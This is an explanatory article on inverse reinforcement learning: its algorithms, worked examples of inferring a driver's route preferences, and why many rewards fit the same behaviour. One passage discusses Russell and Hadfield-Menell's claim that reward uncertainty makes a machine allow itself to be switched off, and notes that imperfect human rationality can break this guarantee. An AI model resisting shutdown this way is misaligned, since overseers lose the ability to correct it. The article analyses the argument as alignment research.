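# Inverse reinforcement learning for value alignment and explainability: claimed benefits and the evidence for them

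## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is it claimed to offer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent can be a driver, a foraging bee or a computer program. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

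### The model and the choice rule

Both methods rest on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time. For example, a woman might travel to work each morning by bicycle or by bus. The states are the situations she can be in, such as at home in the rain, at the stop with no bus in sight, or at her desk. The actions are what she can do in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, such as the chance that the bus comes within five minutes. The reward function might subtract one point for every ten minutes of travel and three points for arriving wet. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for what she does, or how likely she is to do it, in each state, such as "cycle unless it rains".

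The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she can expect afterwards if she goes on to choose well:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the best value available from the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Standing at a bus stop earns her no reward in itself, so its value comes from the states that can follow.

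In IRL, the observer knows every part of this model except the reward function r. Somebody who knows the roads and the timetable watches the commuter for two months, then looks for a reward function that makes sense of her choices. This requires an assumption about how her behaviour depends on reward, a point central to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). Under the simplest assumption, that she always takes the action with the highest Q, a single bus ride on a sunny morning would rule out every reward function that favours cycling in dry weather, even though she may only have been half asleep.

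A softer assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a choice becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The number β measures how closely her choices follow value. Suppose cycling is worth 2 this morning and the bus 1. At β = 0 she picks at random. At β = 1 she cycles 73 per cent of the time, at β = 3 about 95 per cent, and as β grows without limit the chance that she takes the bus approaches zero. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats β as a measure of how rational the person is. It derives the Boltzmann rule from the premise that the person settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice patterns that fit this premise, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the premise. A wider margin gives a lower β.

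Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions and interpret it differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always do what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything they see. A low β then reflects how much the observer does not know. For example, the commuter who took the bus on a sunny day may have had a sore knee. Both interpretations give identical choice probabilities, so her record of journeys cannot show which is right. The difference matters when someone wants to use the inferred reward to explain or correct her behaviour.

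### Copying, comparing and inferring

If the goal is only to imitate what a person did, there is no need to infer a reward. Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations (recorded behaviour) as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict the demonstrated action in each state. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned to steer this way. Large language models also learn this way in their first stage of training, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. In this MDP, which lacks only a reward, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the model learns to predict what human writers put next.

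When a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it lands in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and tends to make more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar restate a bound that Ross and colleagues proved in 2011. If the policy errs at rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε. If the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert for the right action in whatever state it reaches, the bound drops to Tε. For an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, ignoring a constant, the bound falls from 100 mistakes to 1.

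The better bound comes from practice in the environment with an expert available. It doesn't involve a reward function, so it isn't an argument for learning rewards. IRL adds a reward function that can score the learner's actions as it practises, so the learner can try actions the expert never took.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, also learns a reward, from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability

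exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂))

which is the Boltzmann rule with two options on the table and β set to 1.

This shared rule connects RLHF to IRL. Jeon and colleagues treat both kinds of evidence as choices from a set, which is the two items shown in a comparison and, implicitly, every course of action the person could have taken in a demonstration. In their example, a robot on a small grid has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. A person who prefers a path around the rug to a path across it rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A person who demonstrates the path around the rug also reveals that the goal is worth reaching. The demonstration carries more information, but nobody sees the set of alternatives, and a learner that assumes the wrong set will draw the wrong conclusions. Comparisons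 are also easier for people, because someone who could not write a good answer can often still tell which of two is better.

Sun and van der Schaar go further and classify RLHF as a form of IRL. The label is defensible, but RLHF learns from people's judgments of a machine's output, whereas IRL as Russell first posed it learns from what an agent does in pursuit of its own goals. What people approve of in a chatbot's answer may be a poor guide to the goals they pursue.

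### From bees to human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Russell was motivated partly by models of animal and human learning. A biologist who models a bee as a collector of nectar assumes the reward in advance, but the bee may also be weighing distance or danger. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still give foraging bees and songbirds as examples of what the method is for.

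In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) presented algorithms and proposed using them to learn skilled behaviour from an expert and to find the reward function "being optimized by a natural system". They also found that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which remains a problem in the field.

Engineers were mostly interested in the skills. The reference-work entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how they spent significant effort tweaking hand-written rewards until the best policy did the task they had in mind. A driver can trade off speed, distance to the car in front and lane changes without being able to state the weight given to each. If a program could recover those weights from driving data, engineers would no longer have to tweak them by hand.

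The safety argument for IRL came later and required much more of it. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that the standard way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can, is dangerous because designers leave out things that people care about. He proposed three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. IRL is an obvious candidate for inferring preferences from behaviour, and the book explores it in that role. The machine is meant to serve the preferences it infers without adopting them, so a robot that sees somebody reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

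### Prediction, performance and values

A reward function that was good enough for the biologist or the engineer may not be good enough for Russell's purpose. It may predict what a person will do next, or lead to good performance when a machine trains on it, without correctly describing what the person cares about.

Suppose the observer concludes that the commuter enjoys cycling, when she actually hates waiting at the bus stop. The mistaken reward still predicts her mornings correctly, and a travel app built on it would get her to work on time. The error would show only if something like a doubling of the number of buses shortened her wait, because she would then take the bus while the mistaken reward still predicted that she would cycle.

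Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly but is generally not the true one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is good enough for an engineer who only needs the task done well, but it means that a learned reward can lead to good performance and still be wrong about what the expert values. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes between learning the reward for its own sake and learning it only to obtain a policy.

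### What advocates claim, and what would count as evidence

The most modest claim is that a machine can learn a reward that nobody can write down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) argues that a hand-written reward for driving would have to list everything a good driver does and give each item a weight, down to how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Sun and van der Schaar make the same case for helpfulness in a chatbot. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical advantage, which is that the data can be recordings of people performing a task, with no need to interrupt them. The test of this claim is whether a system trained on the learned reward does the task better, as judged by the people who wanted it done, than one trained on the best reward an engineer could write.

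Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This is large-scale evidence that the method can perform well, and it would hold even if the model's parameters misrepresented what travellers value.

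Ng and Russell also held that a reward carries over to new situations better than copied actions do. The Gradient quotes them as calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, the rule "cycle unless it rains" is useless in a city without bicycles, but a dislike of delay and wet clothes can still guide the choice of transport there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, described IRL in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018) as a way of modelling behaviour with a built-in bias. It assumes that the agent has a goal, and this assumption governs how the model generalises.

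Economists rely on the same idea when they predict the effect of a policy with no precedent. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred Danes' preferences about cars under the country's high tax on new ones, then simulated what people would buy under other taxes. The simulations are only as good as the inferred preferences, and Denmark has varied the tax too little for anyone to check them. An experimenter has to test transfer in a changed environment, because good results in the environment that supplied the demonstrations are not evidence of it. This requires training a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment and measuring its regret, the value lost by following that policy instead of the best one. The experimenter also has to test a cloned policy there for comparison.

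A stronger claim is that the method captures human values. AIhub says IRL could learn representations of human preferences from raw observations of what people do. Russell's example is a household robot that won't cook the cat, even though nobody has told it not to. Accurate prediction cannot establish this claim. A learner that observes a smoker and infers that she values cigarettes above her health will predict her next purchase very well, but if she has been trying to quit for years, it is wrong about her values. The evidence has to come from people's considered judgements about cases absent from the data, and especially about cases where people act against what they care about.

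Russell and Hadfield-Menell also claim that uncertainty about the reward makes a machine defer to people. A machine that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence about what they want. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell said the main condition for guaranteeing this is that the machine takes the person to be perfectly rational, and that a small amount of irrationality can break the guarantee. The theorem therefore supports the claim only to the extent that its assumptions hold for real people. Supporting the claim would also require tests of whether a machine still defers after it has observed someone for a long time and its uncertainty has shrunk.

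The claim that IRL explains decisions goes back to Ng and Russell's "natural system". If a reward function produced the behaviour, stating that function explains why it occurred. This claim needs evidence that the explanation is both faithful and useful to people. A faithful explanation states what produced the decision, so changing the part of the reward it cites should change the decision. The 360 million parameters behind the Google Maps routes could be faithful in this sense but explain nothing to a driver. Only user studies can show whether an explanation is useful, for instance by testing whether people who have seen the reward predict the system's next move better.

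Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want a learned reward that engineers can audit, edit and reuse, much as they maintain software. They argue that ordinary IRL and RLHF do not offer this. Traditional IRL alternates between adjusting the reward and training a policy against it, so the reward comes to depend on that policy's quirks. Direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model, encodes people's preferences in the language model's weights. In both cases, they argue, developers cannot carry the safety work over to the next model or correct it without retraining, a problem they call "Alignment Waste".

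Their alternative learns a score from expert data alone, without using a policy. States that resemble the expert data score high and others score low. Known bad examples, where they exist, are used as a contrast. A tunable function then turns the score into a reward. They also propose a repair cycle in which software agents search for errors in the reward, a human expert reviews the findings, and a patch is accepted only if automated tests show that it has broken nothing else.

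All of this is a proposal, published in a conference track for speculative ideas. It includes no experiments, only a picture of a toy world in which the audit catches a region where the model had extrapolated badly. Malomgré and Simoens concede that the designs easiest to edit, which judge a new case by its similarity to stored examples, often struggle with complex data. Deep networks generalise well, but they are hard to edit locally and can lose other knowledge when changed. The score also measures resemblance to an expert rather than how good an action is, so an expert's habitual mistakes will score high, and a good action that no expert took may score low. Even a careful audit of such a reward could confirm only that it accurately records what experts do.

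In a convincing test, researchers would plant a fault in a learned reward, and auditors who did not know where it was would have to find it by inspecting the reward and then correct it. A policy retrained on the corrected reward would have to stop showing the fault's effects and otherwise behave as before.

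## How does an algorithm get from behaviour to a reward?

In a small enough case, one can work out a reward from behaviour by hand. Suppose a driver has two ways to get to work. Route A takes 10 minutes and passes a school. Route B takes 15 minutes and avoids it. Over several months the driver takes B on 80 per cent of days. An observer assumes that the reward for a trip has the form

reward = −w_t × minutes − w_s × school

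where "school" is 1 if the route passes the school and 0 otherwise. The weight w_t is the cost of a minute and w_s is the cost of passing the school. The observer has to find these two numbers.

Route A is worth −10w_t − w_s and route B is worth −15w_t. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the logarithm of the odds of choosing B equals B's value minus A's. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so

−5w_t + w_s = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

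This is one equation with two unknowns. It fits both a driver who doesn't care how long the trip takes (w_t = 0, w_s = 1.39) and one who is in a great hurry but also very anxious about the school (w_t = 1, w_s = 6.39). Observing the same choice on more days would estimate the 80 per cent more precisely but would never distinguish the two drivers.

Then roadworks stretch route B to 20 minutes, and the driver starts to split evenly between the routes. Even odds mean equal values:

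−10w_t + w_s = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w_t = 0.277 and w_s = 2.77, so avoiding the school is worth 10 minutes to this driver. The driver who didn't care about time would have stayed on B on 80 per cent of days, and the hurried one on about 3 per cent. The inferred weights also predict choices that haven't been observed. If the roadworks ease and B takes 17 minutes, the driver should take it on about 70 per cent of days.

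The data contained neither β nor the list of things the driver might care about, so the observer had to supply them. At β = 2, both weights would halve, but the school would still be worth 10 minutes.

Real problems have thousands of states, and the value of a choice depends on many later choices. The main families of algorithms differ in how they handle this complexity, what they assume about the demonstrator, and whether they return a reward.

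### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assume a demonstrator who never makes a mistake and a learner that knows what the demonstrator does in every state. Each action then yields an inequality instead of an equation. Let a₁ stand for the demonstrator's action in each state, and let the reward depend only on the state. Since every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, a₁ is the best choice if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

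P_a₁ V ≥ P_a V

Here P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and V lists the value of each state to someone who goes on behaving like the demonstrator. V follows from the reward by adding up discounted future rewards, V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives a condition on the reward alone:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

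The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities are exactly those for which the behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every action then earns the same. Ng and Russell's algorithm therefore chooses among the candidates by maximising the total margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. A cap on the size of the reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Other versions handle infinite state spaces and demonstrators known only through a sample of their trajectories.

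The algorithm returns a single reward function for which the demonstrated behaviour is guaranteed to be optimal. That function may not be the demonstrator's own reward, because preferring wide margins and mostly zero rewards is only a plausible rule of thumb.

Assuming that the driver chooses perfectly also leads to a useless answer when the driver's choices are inconsistent. If the driver always took B at 15 minutes and always took A when B needed 20, the inequalities would put the value of avoiding the school between 5 and 10 minutes. But the driver sometimes takes each route under both conditions, and an optimal agent does that only when the two routes are exactly equal in value. Avoiding the school would have to be worth exactly 5 minutes and also exactly 10. Only w_t = w_s = 0 satisfies both, so the method would conclude that the driver cares about neither travel time nor avoiding the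 school.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng assume less. Their expert tries to maximise a reward but need not succeed. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, such as which lane the car is in, and w is the list of unknown weights. For any policy π, they define its feature expectations as the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

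μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π]

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. In the first months of the example, the driver averages 14 minutes per trip and passes the school on one day in five. A machine with the same two averages does exactly as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if it hasn't learned the driver's weights.

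The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with total size at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

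Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It guesses a reward under which the expert outperforms every policy in the current collection. When no guess gives the expert a lead of more than ε, at least one of those policies performs within ε of the expert under the true reward. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages within ε of the expert's.

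Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a number of rounds that grows only a little faster than the number of features k. They also give a number of demonstrations that is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With 15 features, γ = 0.9, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, this comes to about 19,000 trajectories. In practice the method needed far fewer. On a 128 by 128 grid, it approached the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. The comparison favoured the IRL method somewhat, because only that method had an exact model of the grid to plan with.

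The guarantee covers only performance, and the weights are a by-product of the search. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced every style, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The weights were mostly sensible. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the crashing style. But the careful style was also meant to favour the middle lane over the left lane, and the weights for those lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077. Although the algorithm imitated this style successfully, anyone reading the weights would have concluded that the driver had almost no preference between the two lanes.

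*Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* also observes that a group of methods that fit feature weights, including Ng and Russell's, really target the behaviour rather than the reward. For someone who wants to learn human values, this means that the field's best-known guarantee does not cover the reward they are after. The guarantee also measures the learner against the expert, so a learner that matches a poor driver will drive poorly.

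### Maximum entropy

When there are many possible routes, many different mixtures of them have the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one mixture to another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the averages. It is the distribution that commits to no preference beyond what the averages require. In an environment without chance, it takes the form

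P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ)

where f is the path's total feature counts, θ is the list of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths, and it is the rule that gave the driver's weights above. The demonstrator can make mistakes, but expensive mistakes have to be exponentially rarer than cheap ones.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the observed paths. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is

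average feature counts in the demonstrations − average feature counts the model expects

If the driver passes the school less often than the model predicts, the weight on schools goes down. When the two averages agree, the gradient is zero and the search stops, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. If the environment has no randomness, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

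That doesn't make the answer unique. With only the 15-minute data, plain gradient ascent from zero weights ends at w_t = −0.27 and w_s = 0.05. These weights fit the data perfectly, but they describe a driver who enjoys time on the road and hardly minds the school. The same search reaches w_t = 0.277 and w_s = 2.77 only with the 20-minute data.

A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the model's averages in two passes. The backward pass starts from the destination and, for each road segment, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination, which gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment.

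Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route: miles on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and counts of each type of turn. The researchers fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The weights can be converted into seconds, so they could also report how many seconds of driving a left turn is equivalent to.

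The closest competitor, at 77.3 per cent, applied the Boltzmann rule to each turn instead of to whole paths. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them share their first road, a driver who chooses turn by turn takes each first road half the time, so the lone route gets 50 per cent and the others get 25 each. In the maximum entropy model, each route gets a third. That model also gave the routes drivers actually took nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the turn-by-turn model did. These results come from taxi drivers and don't settle how people choose in general. Counting whole paths also has its own oddity, since two routes that differ by one side street count as separate options.

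For environments with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that makes gambles look too attractive, because it weights each action by the average of its exponentiated rewards. Suppose one action earns 0 for certain and another earns +3 or −3 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 0, but the average of exp(3) and exp(−3) is about 10, while exp(0) is 1, so the model predicts that a person will gamble 91 per cent of the time. An observer who used this model could mistake ordinary caution for a dislike of whatever the gamble might win.

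A later version called maximum causal entropy IRL fixes this by letting choices depend only on what the person knows at the time. Gleave (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. Its demonstrator values variety as well as reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives what this implies for the value of a state:

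V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

A smooth maximum replaces the value of the best action and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The rest of the model is unchanged, and the person still chooses by the Boltzmann rule at β = 1. In the gamble above, both actions now have the same Q, so the person picks each half the time. With three equal routes, the branch that leads to two of them gains log 2 in value, so drivers take it twice as often as the other branch and each route again gets a third of the drivers.

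### A distribution over rewards

The methods so far return one reward or one policy, even when the data leave several possibilities open. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every candidate reward. They start with a prior, P(R), which states how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the behaviour, and update it with Bayes' rule:

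P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor after the prior is the Boltzmann probability of one observed action, so the calculation again assumes that the demonstrator usually but not always chooses well. It also assumes a fixed policy, which rules out a demonstrator who is still learning or exploring.

The three candidate drivers all choose B on 80 per cent of days when it takes 15 minutes: one is indifferent to time, one has w_t = 0.277 and w_s = 2.77, and one is in a great hurry. If the observer starts by giving each a probability of one third, no amount of 15-minute data will change those probabilities. But if the observed driver then takes B on five of the first ten days of roadworks, the second candidate's probability rises to 90 per cent, the indifferent driver's falls to 10 per cent, and the hurried driver's falls almost to zero. These probabilities show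 that some uncertainty remains, which a single pair of weights would have hidden.

The prior expresses outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior under which most states probably have rewards near zero, and another, for tasks with a goal, under which a few states probably have high rewards and the rest low ones. They also prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior of the first kind. The algorithm's preference for sparse rewards is therefore a built-in assumption about the demonstrator. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this point to most earlier algorithms by fitting them into one Bayesian framework.

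A machine with a distribution over rewards can average them and plan for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. In the example, a machine planning for the average would accept a detour of up to about 10.5 minutes to avoid the school. The theorem applies when the machine has to commit to a policy without learning anything more; if it could ask the driver, it would have reason to keep the candidate rewards separate.

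The probabilities are right if the prior and the choice rule are right, but they are hard to compute because each candidate reward needs its own solution of the MDP. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small steps and reuses the current best policy at each one, because a small change in the reward usually changes the policy only slightly. In randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, the method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's did. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a sampler that moves through action values instead, since computing a reward from values takes much less computation than planning to get values from a reward.

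### Training against a classifier

All these methods plan repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust note that one step of the simplest planning algorithm takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A robot with six continuous measurements, each divided into ten intervals, has a million states, so a single step could take a trillion operations per action. Planning also requires the transition probabilities, which may be unknown.

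Adversarial IRL avoids both problems by training two neural networks against each other. In the version that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed, one network is a policy that acts in the environment. The other is part of a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert and not from the policy:

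D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function to learn. Training repeats three steps. First, the policy acts and the program records its behaviour. Next, the discriminator learns to tell these recordings from the expert's. Finally, the policy trains to increase the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is high for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

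The driver's first months can be used to work out f. Suppose the policy starts by choosing each route half the time. The best possible discriminator then gives a choice of B a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent, of having come from the driver. The formula gives that number only if exp f is 0.8 for route B, and by the same reasoning exp f is 0.2 for route A. The two values of f therefore differ by ln 4, as in the hand calculation. The policy now gets a higher reward for B and shifts towards it, until it also takes B 80 per cent of the time and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

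But this f is just the logarithm of the driver's choice probabilities, which is the reward that Rawat and Rust warned can reproduce any behaviour without being the true one. Fu and colleagues recognised the problem and split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h accounts for the value of being well placed for the future. If the true reward depends only on the state, the environment has no randomness and its states are sufficiently interconnected, then a fully trained g provably equals the true reward up to a constant. In toy worlds with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, and it describes the end point of training, which neural networks may not reach. The method also requires the learner to practise in the environment.

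Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a close relative, uses a classifier with no special structure. At the end of successful training, the classifier outputs one half for every input, which makes it useless as a reward, so GAIL returns only a policy. Fu and colleagues found the two methods about equally good at plain imitation, so the case for the extra structure depends on what happens when the environment changes.

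### What the designer leaves out

All these methods choose among rewards that the designer has made it possible to express. Suppose the observer of the driver had listed only minutes and had never thought of the school. The 15-minute data then give −5w_t = ln 4, or w_t = −0.277, which fits perfectly but implies that the driver enjoys long trips. With equal numbers of days at 15 and 20 minutes, the best single weight is about −0.049. The model then predicts that the driver will take B more often as it gets slower, rising from 56 to 62 per cent of days, but the driver's actual use of B fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The poor fit could alert the observer that something is missing, but it would not identify what.

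A feature can also stand in for something the model doesn't measure. If the road past the school has speed bumps, the weight of 2.77 may be partly or wholly due to the bumps. The taxi study has the same weakness. Its 22 features describe only roads and turns, although Ziebart and colleagues suppose that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance. If drivers avoid a street because it feels dangerous at night, the model can represent that only as a dislike of narrow roads, slow roads or some other measured feature of the street.

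Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds when the list of features misses part of the true reward, but it is weaker. The learner may then do worse than the expert by an amount proportional to the largest reward the features miss in any one state. At γ = 0.9, the loss can add up over time to 20 times that missed reward, because at every step the learner can forgo a reward the expert gained and also incur a penalty the expert avoided. The bound would not be reassuring for a car whose features leave out pedestrians.

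Adding features has drawbacks too. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action can express any reward. But the number of demonstrations in their bound grows with the number of features, and with features that specific, a weight learned for one street would give no information about the next. On the grid, their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features mattered. In practice, a designer who wants to learn from a few hours of driving has to decide beforehand most of what a driver could care about.

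Neural networks can build their own features from raw data, which removes much of this work, but they can't use information that the data don't contain. If the recordings come from GPS and the map doesn't mark schools, a network of any size can at best learn that the driver avoids certain coordinates. Fu and colleagues' restriction to state-only rewards also limits what the reward can depend on. A driver who hates turning left has a preference about an action, and g(s) can represent it only if the state description includes the turn the driver has just made.

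## If people act rationally, does their behaviour reveal a unique reward?

Rational behaviour does not reveal a unique reward. Even if the assumed model of choice is exactly right, the person's goals never change, and the observer has watched long enough to know exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, many reward functions will fit the behaviour perfectly. Some differ in ways that never affect a decision, but others would lead a machine to do the wrong thing if its environment changed.

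### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, which assume that people choose perfectly. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone with this reward would choose at random, so regular patterns in a person's choices rule it out.

Behaviour also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. A perfect optimiser makes the same choices if all the rewards double, and under the Boltzmann rule a lower β can offset the doubling, as with the driver's weights. A commuter who cycles on most days may have a weak preference and choose carefully, or have a strong one and make more mistakes. In a task with no end, adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choices unchanged. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call such differences "representational" and compare them to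 counting in dollars or in cents. That is reasonable when a machine serves one person, but a machine that serves two would need to know whose preference is stronger, and their separate choices do not reveal this.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change, called potential shaping. Give every state s any number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for each step from s to s′ to

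R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential now earns a bonus, and leaving it takes the bonus away. Adding up the discounted rewards along a path cancels the potentials of every state except the starting state s₀, which contributes −Φ(s₀). The person's actions don't affect that term, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

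### Why the difference matters when the environment changes

Suppose a person in state s can go right to state R, for a reward of 1, or left to state L, for a reward of 0. The person then leaves R or L, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the task. If γ is 1, Φ(R) is −5 and every other potential is 0, the shaped reward is −4 for going right, 0 for going left and 5 for leaving R. Going right is still better, with a total reward of 1 compared with 0 for going left, as under the true reward.

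Suppose somebody swaps the destinations, so that "right" leads to L and "left" leads to R, while a machine keeps the numbers it learned for each action.

| Path | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: right, then leave R | 1 + 0 = 1 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Original: left, then leave L | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Swapped: right, then leave L | 1 + 0 = 1 | −4 + 0 = −4 |
| Swapped: left, then leave R | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

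A machine trained on the shaped reward now goes left, which scores 5 against −4 for going right, although going right is still better under the true reward. No amount of data from the original environment would have exposed the error. The shaped reward would also mislead anybody who read it as an explanation, because it suggests that the person dislikes going right and loves leaving R.

The failure depends on storing one number per action. The 1999 result concerns rewards attached to a whole step, including its destination, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that shaping such rewards preserves the best policy in every environment. If the machine reapplied the shaping formula after the swap, the reward would be 1 for going right to L, −5 for going left to R, and 5 for leaving R, so going right would again be best. But the machine's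 data include no example of anyone going right and arriving in L, so it can't learn that reward from them.

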